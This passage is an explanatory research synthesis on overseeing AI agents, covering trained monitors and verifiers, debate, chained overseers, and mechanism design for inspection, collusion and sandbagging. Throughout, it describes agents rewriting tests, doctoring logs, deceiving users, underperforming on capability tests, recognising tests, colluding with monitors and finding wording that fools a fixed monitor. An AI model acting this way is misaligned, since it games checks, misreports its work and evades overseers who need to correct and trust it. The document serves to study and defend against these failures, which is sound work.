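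Few published tests are large enough to show which row of the table a detector belongs in. The blackjack task had 20 honest runs, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a firm would need about 30,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman report results at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, which is stricter than usual. They also found that a threshold set on one batch of honest episodes no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate when the prompts were reworded.

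All these figures are based on a fixed catch rate for the detector. Agents that know what it checks for can lower that rate. Researchers have tried training monitors against such agents.

### Will these signals last?

The detectors depend on features of current models that developers didn't design for oversight and might lose. In *Loss of Oversight*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examine this risk. They draw on a literature review, their own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities. They consider five sources of signal: what models do, the reasoning they write out, their internal activations and circuits, the form in which they store memories, and training that makes them more honest about themselves.

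For each source, the report describes what overseers currently rely on and how it could degrade. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen and concludes that what overseers rely on today is likely to degrade unless developers intervene. In its ratings of these problems, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI research is fully automated. The ratings are the team's judgements, and the experts disagreed on important points, such as whether future models will reason in internal states that nobody can read.

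White-box methods would be the natural fallback if written reasoning became less informative. The report calls them a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers have started using simple probes in some products, but use more advanced methods only experimentally, in audits. Mohsin and Rahman's results fit this assessment. A probe that catches 45% of attempts is worth having as one alarm among several, but it doesn't justify a firm reading less of what its agents write.

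In Taylor's personal view, overseers can usually catch current models that deliberately do something bad. This may not hold for a group of agents, because an overseer may have to combine several transcripts to see what the group did. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, lists communication between agents among the things to watch. It also warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

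The report recommends that developers use several methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and that they keep the most informative and fragile signals out of training. If a developer trains a model on its written reasoning, for example, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. The report also recommends keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. With such a log, the clinic's overseer could rerun a job from just before the suspect step and see whether changing that step changes the result. This would be a better way to test who was at fault than asking a model to guess from the transcript.

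Good logging won't be enough if the logged content becomes unreadable. Agents currently store their memories and write to one another in text, but Taylor and colleagues think future systems may store memories as lists of numbers instead. With a tamper-evident log, the overseer could still prove that nobody had altered an entry, but couldn't tell what the entry meant.

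## Can a second AI that reads the full record make up for what people miss?

Agents can learn to avoid a fixed detector. Li and colleagues therefore train a monitor alongside the agent, so that the monitor learns to recognise new forms of deception as they appear. The monitor reads the whole trajectory, including everything the overseer doesn't see. It is also a language model and could miss deception or report deception that isn't there, so a separate verifier checks its reports.

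### An agent, a monitor and a verifier

The agent does its job first, which produces a trajectory τ, and the evaluator scores the evidence o as before. The monitor then reads both and makes a claim, which either exposes a particular deception or says that there was none. The verifier compares the claim with the record and gives it a score V. For some positive number c, a perfect verifier gives these scores:

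| What the agent did | What the monitor claims | V |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived | The deception that took place | +c |
| Deceived | No deception, or the wrong one | −c |
| Acted honestly | No deception | 0 |
| Acted honestly | Some deception | −c |

The monitor earns V, and the agent earns

R_obs(o) − λV

where R_obs(o) is the evaluator's score and λ sets how much a confirmed accusation costs the agent. If the payments coder rewrites the refund test, the monitor does best by pointing to that edit. If the coder repairs the fault, the monitor does best by saying that it found nothing. When V is negative, the formula would pay the agent for the monitor's mistakes, so in their experiments Li and colleagues count negative scores as zero for the agent.

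Li and colleagues look for what they call a subgame-perfect oversight equilibrium, in which the monitor makes the highest-scoring claim about every possible trajectory, including those the agent never produces, and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. If the monitor's claims had to be the best only for trajectories the agent produces, then once the coder had stopped rewriting tests, the monitor could stop looking for rewritten tests without lowering its score, and the coder could gain by starting again. Li and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the possible states, actions and claims are finite in number. The proof works backwards from the monitor's claims. Each trajectory has a best claim, and once those claims are fixed, the agent faces an ordinary planning problem with known penalties, which has a best solution.

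An equilibrium like this is useful only if the verifier rewards the right claims. Li and colleagues call an equilibrium faithful if the monitor's claims are always correct and the agent never deceives.

### How large does the penalty have to be?

With a perfect verifier, every equilibrium is faithful under two conditions. At least one of the truly best policies must be free of deception. Call it h. And for every deceptive policy π, the expected penalty must exceed what π gains over h from evaluation error:

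λ E[V] > Δ(π) − Δ(h)

Here E[V] is the score of the best available claim, averaged over the trajectories that π produces.

In the earlier example, the honest policy was worth 10 and scored 8, while the concealing policy was worth 6 and scored 9. Their evaluation errors were −2 and +3, so the theorem requires an expected penalty above 5. But the agent only compares 8 with 9 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 1 would make it choose honesty. The other 4 points are the difference in true value, which the proof drops because it can only lower the penalty needed. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

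The exact requirement for a single deceptive policy is that the penalty exceed J_obs(π) − J_obs(h), which depends only on scores the evaluator gives out. This helps the clinic's overseer, who knows her own scores but not the true value of the work. But she would still have to meet the requirement for every deceptive policy, including ones she has never thought of. It is safer to make the penalty larger than anything a job can earn. Li and colleagues do this for tasks with rewards between 0 and 1 by setting λ above 1.

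The theorem rules out deceptive policies, but it doesn't guarantee good work, because the agent still picks whichever honest policy scores best. The reminder coder that spent half its budget on a long, accurate report about its emails would face no penalty, because it deceived nobody. So the game addresses deceptive inflation but not overjustification.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Real verifiers make mistakes. Let ε be the largest difference, over all trajectories and claims, between the verifier's average score and the correct score. Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is still faithful if ε < c/2 and the penalty meets a stricter condition.

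The limit of c/2 comes from the table of scores, in which a correct claim always beats an incorrect one by at least c. Mistakes can lower the correct claim's score by up to ε and raise the incorrect one's by up to ε, which leaves a lead of at least c − 2ε. Suppose c is 1 and the agent was honest. If ε is 0.4, saying "no deception" scores at least −0.4 and a false accusation scores at most −0.6, so the truth still scores higher. If ε is 0.6, "no deception" could score as low as −0.6 and a false accusation as high as −0.4, so the monitor may score higher by making a false accusation.

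The stricter penalty condition is

λ Σ (P_π(τ) − P_h(τ)) (V(τ) − ε) > Δ(π) − Δ(h)

where P_π(τ) is the probability that policy π produces trajectory τ, V(τ) is the score of the best claim about it, and the sum covers only trajectories that π produces more often than h does. Suppose the concealing policy deceives in every job, with c at 1 and ε at 0.4. A correct accusation might score only 0.6, which leaves 0.2 after subtracting ε. To guarantee more than 5 points, λ must be above 25, compared with 5 for a perfect verifier. Honest agents could suffer under such heavy penalties, because a verifier this unreliable could cost them up to 10 points per job on average.

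"No deception" is the hardest claim to verify, because the overseer would have to read everything to check it. To check an accusation, she can look at the passage it refers to. Suppose she checks accusations perfectly and gives every "no deception" a score of 0. When the monitor misses a deception, her error is c, twice the theorem's limit. But the monitor still does best by telling the truth, because a correct accusation scores c, "no deception" scores 0 and a false accusation scores −c. A person who can only check accusations may therefore be a good enough verifier, as long as the monitor aims only to maximise its score.

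### What happened in training

In the experiments, the monitor had to quote the suspect behaviour, quote evidence and explain the problem in one sentence. A program checked that the quotations appeared word for word in the record. Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, then judged whether the quotations supported the explanation. Without the program, Qwen3-8B approved about half of the claims it should have rejected, and the agent used the forbidden answer tool on 99.9% of search questions.

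Li and colleagues trained three small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on the search, shopping and role-playing tasks that had taught agents to cheat or deceive in earlier runs. Each cell of the table shows the number for the best alternative, then the number for the agent with a trained monitor. The alternatives include fixed monitors, general safety training and training a model to check its own reasoning.

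| | Gemma 3, 4B | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: deceptive answers | 60.4% → 6.3% | 22.4% → 9.4% | 18.1% → 7.2% |
| Search: correct without the forbidden tool | 21.3% → 38.2% | 27.6% → 46.8% | 37.6% → 47.4% |
| Shopping: success without restricted tools | 17.2% → 67.2% | 15.6% → 79.7% | 80.5% → 85.9% |

The average gains are 26.0, 15.3 and 39.8 percentage points. Most of this comes from the two smaller models, while the largest gained only 10.9, 9.8 and 5.4 points. Deception stayed between 6% and 9% in the role-play, although the paper describes it as close to zero in all three tasks. The role-play figures are hard to measure precisely because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced them, and it disagreed with human labels on about 7% of the samples that people checked.

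Training the monitor made a large difference. When Li and colleagues kept the same kind of monitor fixed, the 8-billion-parameter agent deceived users in 96.6% of role-plays. Under another fixed monitor, deception fell at first, then rose sharply as agents found wording that the monitor accepted. Some agents admitted a mistake but described a deliberate act as an accident.

A weaker monitor, with 3 billion parameters, also worked. It took longer to learn, but the 8-billion-parameter agent it watched ended up deceiving in 5.6% of role-plays and did about as well as before on the other tasks. The verifier was still as large as the agent, so this doesn't show that small models alone can oversee a larger one.

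The experiments also don't show that the theorem's conditions held. Li and colleagues estimate ε at 0.18c for their main verifier, from how often it wrongly rejected or approved claims in a sample, but the theorem needs a worst-case value. A verifier that is wrong 9% of the time overall might be wrong every time about one kind of deception, and training would push the agent towards that kind.

### From one agent to an organisation

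The monitor in the game sees τ itself, but a monitor in a firm sees only what the firm logged. If a repaired fault and a rewritten test leave the same log, neither the monitor nor the overseer can tell them apart. The verifier doesn't help, because a quotation from a false log entry still matches the log word for word. The penalty also gives agents more reason to fake the log, as the prospect of inspection did for some agents in July 2026.

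The length of the transcripts is also a problem. Li and colleagues capped prompts at 2,048 tokens in their search task and 5,120 in the shopping task, while many transcripts from the July attack ran to millions of tokens. Every experiment also had a single agent, whereas a monitor would need the transcripts of all three coders to catch the leak of patients' names. The claim format allows up to four pieces of evidence, which could in principle come from different agents, but nobody has tested this. The firm would also have to decide which coder to penalise, and models have done poorly at tracing a failure to the decisive step.

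Finally, the monitor might side with the agents. The game rules this out by assuming that the monitor's only goal is a high V. Most of the experiments started the agent and monitor from the same base model, but then trained them on opposing rewards. A firm that uses one off-the-shelf model for both jobs has no such training to rely on. UK AISI's research agenda *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* treats collusion by monitors as an open problem. It calls for studies of whether models can recognise their own outputs and whether they can settle on a shared strategy without communicating. Rewards might help keep a monitor honest, but only if it puts them ahead of protecting the agents.

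### Debate before a weaker judge

An overseer could judge an argument between two AIs instead of having one AI read everything and report. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. The debaters get opposing rewards, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The judge can be a person or a weaker model, and needs to understand only the point that ends up deciding the argument.

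Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review. One AI submits a large change to a codebase, and a second says that a certain function returns the wrong value for one input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes a single step, where the code calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the change.

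Debate appeals to the clinic's overseer because the debaters do the searching and she checks only the last fact. She still needs a way to check that fact without relying on the debaters. If the version number comes from a file that the first AI can edit, she is again judging by evidence that an agent wrote.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Debate has a known weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so that the argument contains a flaw neither side can find. Suppose the payments coder defends its refund system with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is false. The opponent may know from a failed refund that the conclusion is wrong, but still be unable to say which step is false. If it has to challenge one step and picks at random, it has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note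 that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

In their solution, the first debater, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but the second, the estimator, only gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then say whether one of those probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither debater can find the flaw in the prover's argument, the estimator can still win by giving the claims low probabilities, because the prover can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with a similar amount of computation.

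The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps to be true and the estimator gives each a probability of 0.99, the conclusion's probability falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that remain convincing when these probabilities shift a little, a condition called stability. In the code review, the prover could meet this condition by supplying enough tests that no single one is decisive. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false one. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem contained an error that the July 2026 version fixes.

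*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) strengthens the guarantee. In the earlier protocol, every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. In the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The paper also proves a lower limit on how many human judgments a protocol needs to find a flawed claim if it can ask for judgments but uses no information about how people reach them. The new protocol matches that limit, so reducing the number of judgments further would require some information about how the judge thinks.

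These proofs assume that the debaters try to win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model might avoid using certain strong counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Its safety argument requires evidence that this isn't happening, which nobody yet knows how to get. The argument also applies only where a few mistakes can't do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety argument this way at present.

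### Does debate help in experiments?

To test debate, researchers need a judge who knows less than the debaters, and limiting what the judge can see is a convenient way to create one. In a common design, the debaters can read a story that the judge can't. UK AISI suggests extending this to tests where the judge sees only some of an agent's actions, which would be closer to the clinic's case.

Debate has tended to help in the hidden-story experiments, but less when the judge can read the text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking. Finding evidence would still be useful to an overseer with a million unread transcripts. But the debaters in those experiments could not rewrite the stories.

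Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. Using programming and logic puzzles, they compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI defends its answer unopposed. Debate improved the judge's marking for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally, and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as they acknowledge. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. If that holds for longer work, the clinic's overseer could ask for one independent objection to each ticket and skip the rest of the debate.

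Training on debate is a different test because the debaters can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, but adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so debate closed about 45% of a small gap. With debate, accuracy also didn't fall after its peak, which is more useful because a firm without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

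The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer fixed this but also restricted what the critic could explain. Kenton and colleagues think training on debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, though an extra round of debate made up for the judge's weakness.

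The evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. By design, about half of these judges started with the wrong general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement.

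| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People voting in groups, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, but their 57.6% accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from a coin flip. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. When groups of similar AI judges discussed a case, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than incorrect ones. In more diverse groups, the pattern reversed. A firm that replaces one AI judge with a panel of copies may therefore gain little.

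Debate also relies on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. This helps debate only if those beliefs are true. When models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's apparent views rather than the one they believed.

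### Chains of overseers

If a weaker AI can oversee a somewhat stronger one, a developer might build a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger model, which then becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would succeed.

They had models play four games between a Guard, which stands for the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two:

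p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general Elo rating, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The lines let them estimate the Guard's chance of winning for any gap in general ability. A chain succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step, so they multiplied the chances of winning each step and chose the number of steps with the highest product.

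More steps don't always help. Suppose ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and the target is 400 points stronger than the first Guard. If neither role has an advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. If a Guard is rated 400 points above a Houdini of equal general ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three 56%. A chain therefore helps when the game already favours the overseer.

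For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimates with the best number of steps were:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

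Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The other three games have much lower success rates, but random play almost never succeeds in them. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens. In backdoor code, the game closest to the clinic team's work, greater general ability helped the attacker more than the auditor. The stronger attackers were more likely to write flaws that worked, but they weren't better at hiding them.

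These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. Engels and colleagues measured single games and calculated the results for chains from them, so no model in the study was trusted and then used to oversee another. Multiplying the chances treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that one Guard misses could make the next Guard worse. The attackers were instructed to deceive, and the planted flaws were often obvious to people, so a model trained to deceive might do better. The debate estimate assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

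## Can incentives make agents reveal what the overseer cannot see?

Trained monitors and debaters are useful only while their rewards give them a reason to expose others. Economists studied incentives like these long before AI, because employers, insurers and regulators also depend on people they can't watch. Economists distinguish hidden action (what somebody does unseen) from hidden information (somebody's private knowledge or traits). In mechanism design, they look for rules under which self-interested parties do best by being honest or obedient.

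### Paying for work that nobody saw

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives a standard model of hidden action. An agent works for a principal and chooses an effort a. Effort and luck, written θ, together produce a payoff

x = x(a, θ)

The principal sees the outcome x but neither the agent's effort a nor the luck θ, so she can't tell a lazy agent from an unlucky one. If she could see the effort, she would pay a fixed wage for the agreed amount and penalise anything less. Since she can't, the agent's pay has to depend on x, which makes it depend partly on luck.

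In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner sees his effort, the best contract pays him a flat 0.25 and his effort is 1. If she doesn't, the best contract pays him more the longer the machine runs. His effort then falls by half, and the paper's measure of their joint welfare falls from 0.75 to about 0.56.

Holmstrom proves that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both the principal and the agent better off. The best contract adjusts pay according to how strongly the evidence suggests that the agent broke the agreement. Evidence that honest work could never produce is especially valuable. Suppose the payoff is x = a + z, where a is the agent's effort and z is luck, which always lies between 0 and 1. A payoff below the agreed effort then proves that the agent shirked,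 and a severe enough penalty for such payoffs makes the agent work as agreed, even though the principal never sees its effort.

All this assumes that the agent can't fake the payoff. A broken machine is hard to pass off as a running one, but the clinic's overseer sees test results, which her coders can write themselves, so rewarding those results brings back the problem of rewarding good-looking evidence. Even accurate measures may cover only part of a job. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains that an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist, because strong rewards for the measured tasks lead employees to neglect the others. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from pay for performance to the many non-financial instruments that firms use.

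### The inspection game

The overseer can also inspect the work herself. In the inspection game, a coder decides on each job whether to break a rule and the overseer decides whether to inspect, and neither knows the other's choice. A coder that breaks the rule gains g if she doesn't inspect and loses F if she does. She loses c whenever she inspects and L whenever she misses a violation. The table uses g = 1, F = 9, c = 1 and L = 50.

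| | Overseer inspects | Overseer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Coder violates | Coder −9, overseer −1 | Coder +1, overseer −50 |
| Coder complies | Coder 0, overseer −1 | Coder 0, overseer 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the coder always complies, inspections waste money and the overseer stops them. The coder then starts to violate, so she inspects again. In equilibrium both choose at random, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. If she inspects with probability p, the coder is indifferent when

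(1 − p)g = pF, so p = g/(g + F) = 10%

If the coder violates with probability q, she is indifferent when

qL = c, so q = c/L = 2%

The violation rate doesn't depend on the penalty. If she raises F from 9 to 99, inspections fall from 10% to 1% of jobs, but the coder still violates on 2%. If the coder violated less often, inspections would cost her more than they saved, so she would stop inspecting and violations would rise again. The harsher penalty doesn't save her money either, because she loses as much to additional missed violations as she saves on inspections. Her expected cost stays at 1 per job.

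She does much better if she can commit to an inspection rate. If she inspects 11% of jobs whatever happens, a violation loses the coder 0.1 on average, so it complies, and her cost falls to 0.11 per job. Harsher penalties also become useful, since with F = 99 she needs to inspect only just over 1% of jobs. The hard part is continuing to inspect after months of finding nothing. A program could hold her to the rate by picking jobs at random and blocking their release until somebody has inspected them.

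Partial observability weakens this remedy. If an inspection finds only a share d of violations, the coder's chance of being caught is pd, which must exceed 10% to deter it. When d is one half, the overseer must inspect more than 20% of jobs. If the coder can doctor its logs so that only one inspection in 20 finds the violation, even inspecting every job gives only a 5% chance of catching it, and the coder still gains on average by violating. The overseer would need a penalty above 19, or evidence that the coder can't influence.

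### Who checks the inspector?

The overseer may leave the inspections to the reviewer, but the reviewer could side with the coder. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) studied this problem with a supervisor between the principal and the agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the agent that it can hide but not forge, and the agent can pay the supervisor to hide it.

The bribe a coder would offer depends on how much it would lose if reported. If the inspection has already undone its gain, it would lose F, so it would offer up to 9 points for silence. If silence also lets it keep the gain, it would offer up to 10. The overseer therefore has to reward an honest report by at least that much. Harsh penalties then have another drawback, because raising F to 99 also raises the bribe that her reward must match. Tirole shows that, in his setting, the principal loses nothing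 by considering only contracts that give the supervisor and the agent no reason to collude.

AI agents can bribe each other with favours instead of money. The reviewer might approve the coder's ticket today in return for an approval tomorrow. A reviewer built from the same model as the coder might stay silent without a bribe, in which case the overseer doesn't know what reward would be enough to make it report. And if the reviewer can forge evidence, which Tirole rules out, rewarding reports also rewards false accusations.

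When the coder behaves well, a diligent reviewer and an idle one both report nothing, so the overseer can't reward the diligent one. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes that the principal occasionally and secretly tell the worker to misbehave, and pay the monitor for noticing. The clinic's overseer could instruct the payments coder to weaken a test on one ticket in fifty and remove the change before release. She knows that ticket contains a violation, so she can score the reviewer on it without reading anything else. If the reviewer can't tell which violations she planted, it has to look for all of them.

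The penalty for missing a planted violation has to outweigh the bribes for ignoring real ones. Let s be the share of violations that she planted, B the bribe and P the penalty. A reviewer that ignores everything loses more than it gains if

sP > (1 − s)B

With a bribe of 10, the penalty must exceed 10 if half the violations are planted, and 90 if one in ten is. But the reviewer could tell from a bribe offer that a violation was real, unless the coder also offered bribes for planted ones. The coder could also tell the reviewer which violations the overseer had planted. Both are serious risks in a team whose messages the overseer doesn't see.

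*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much testing depends on the agent not knowing when it is being tested. In the paper's model, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times if no test catches it writing insecure code. An assistant that wrote insecure code at random 1% of the time would pass less than once in 20,000 attempts. A strategic assistant that can't distinguish tests from real use, and gains only from insecure code in real use, lowers its rate to about one in 1,000 to improve its chance of passing. It then passes 37% of the time and, when it does, writes ten insecure programs on average in real use.

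If the assistant can recognise tests, it behaves well in all of them, so adding more doesn't help. Tests also fail if the assistant can serve its own aims while appearing to comply, which Kovařík and colleagues call pretending. Their model concerns agents under test, but a reviewer that could recognise planted violations would similarly defeat Rahman's scheme by reporting only those.

### From employees to AI agents

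*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that principal-agent theory fits teams in which one AI agent gives subtasks to others. The agents know things their supervisor doesn't, and their goals may differ from its goals. A supervising model could try to read everything its agents see and write, but then there would be little reason to delegate.

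The paper also sorts scheming into the economists' categories of hidden action and hidden information. An agent that secretly works against the principal now, such as the payments coder rewriting a test, is a case of hidden action. An agent that behaves well to win trust and misuse it later is a case of hidden information, because it conceals what kind of agent it is. Better monitoring and rewards for results address hidden action, while hidden information calls for screening agents before the overseer grants them more access.

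Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard the miner works. If the miner works hard, the chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold instead of $500 rises from one third to two thirds. A bonus of $100 for the larger find makes the effort worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner can't fake gold, whereas a coding agent can often fake its results. Rauba and colleagues propose a research agenda for that case, but no mechanism.

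### Capabilities can be hidden but not feigned

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) develop the theory in far more detail in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which they mark as preliminary. In their model, the overseer doesn't know what an agent wants, what it can do or what it can find out. She commits in advance to rules that set the agent's permissions and rewards based on its reports. A report can be an answer in an interview, a test score or a record of past behaviour. After reporting, the agent learns more about its task and then acts. The rules therefore have to ensure that the agent does best by being both honest and obedient, since it might otherwise hide an ability in order to misuse it later.

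The central assumption is that an agent can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that is beyond its ability. A high score therefore proves ability, but a low score may be deliberate. Under this assumption, Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle, a classic result in mechanism design. If the overseer can achieve an outcome with some set of rules, she can also achieve it with rules under which each agent does best by reporting truthfully and following the resulting instructions. She can therefore limit her search to rules of this kind. The principle doesn't guarantee that any of them will achieve what she wants, but if none does, no other rules will either.

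One application is to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Another is to refunds. Suppose an agent at the clinic decides what fraction of the fee to refund, and the right fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows the right fraction but prefers to pay more by a fixed amount b, its bias. The overseer doesn't know it and can only cap the refunds. A tight cap limits the effect of the bias but also blocks some large refunds that patients deserve. If she wants to minimise the average squared difference between the refund paid and the right one, the best cap is 1 − b.

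Now suppose she has equal numbers of two models. The weaker can process refunds up to 0.8 of the fee, and the stronger can process any refund. The table applies the paper's formulas to two cases.

| | Biases (weaker, stronger) | Caps she would like | Best caps she can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger model is less biased | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| The stronger model is more biased | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.71 for both |

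In the first case, the stronger model has no reason to fail the test, because failing would lower its cap, and the weaker one can't pass. The overseer therefore does as well as if she knew everything about both. In the second case, she would like to restrict the stronger model more, but it would then fail the test on purpose and receive the looser cap. The test doesn't help her, because she can do no better than give both models the same cap.

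Bergemann and colleagues quote safety policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that require stronger safeguards before the companies deploy more capable models. If a low capability score gives a model more freedom, a strategic model has a reason to underperform.

A weak agent can also sometimes pass. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents could have submitted computed flags for tasks they couldn't solve. The theorem applies only to tests that an agent can't cheat, so an overseer has to secure the test before she relies on the score.

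Agents can fake good motives much more easily than ability. In a second application, all agents are equally able and any of them can claim any bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, as long as no bias is too large, giving every agent the same cap works at least as well as letting agents choose from any menu of permissions. The best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If half the agents have a bias of 0.1 and half a bias of 0.4, this is again about 0.71. Asking agents about their aims doesn't help the overseer here, because they would all give whichever answer got them the permissions they wanted.

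### Scoring agents against one another

With several agents, the overseer can check each report against the others, even if she never learns the truth. In peer scoring, she treats each report as a prediction of the other reports and rewards accurate predictions. This can work because an agent can often use its private information to infer something about what the others know.

Bergemann and colleagues give an example that fits the clinic well. Suppose the refund system has a fault with probability one half, and two coders examine it. If there is no fault, neither coder sees anything wrong. If there is a fault, exactly one coder notices it, and it is equally likely to be either of them. The overseer wants to release the system only if it has no fault, but both coders want it released regardless.

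A coder that notices the fault knows that the other saw nothing. A coder that sees nothing wrong thinks the other also saw nothing with probability 2/3. The overseer scores each report by the prediction that goes with it:

score = 2β(r) − Σβ²

Here β(r) is the predicted probability of the other coder's actual report r, and Σβ² is the sum of the squares of all the predicted probabilities. On average, this score is highest for the correct prediction.

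| A coder's report | Other coder reports nothing wrong | Other coder reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other coder is honest, a coder that noticed the fault scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. One that saw nothing scores 5/9 on average by saying so and 1/3 by inventing a fault. Honesty scores 2/9 more in both cases. The reward rule also subtracts whatever a coder would gain from a release, and the overseer blocks every action except the one the reports call for.

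Under the general theorem, an overseer of two or more agents can get them to carry out any plan they are physically able to follow. The theorem requires that agents with different private information have different beliefs about their peers, and that the overseer knows those beliefs. She must also be able to make rewards as large as she likes and to rule out unwanted actions altogether.

In the example, the overseer needs to know the coders' beliefs to set the right scores. Suppose that whenever one coder notices the fault, there is a 20% chance that the other has noticed it too. If the overseer keeps the old scores, a coder that saw the fault now expects 0.6 for reporting it and about 0.64 for hiding it. She could correct the scores if she knew this probability, but she would have to learn it from agents she doesn't trust.

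Honesty is also only one possible equilibrium. If one coder always reports a fault and the other never does, neither can gain by changing its report, and the overseer learns nothing. Bergemann and colleagues leave it to later work to find mechanisms that exclude such outcomes and deter collusion.

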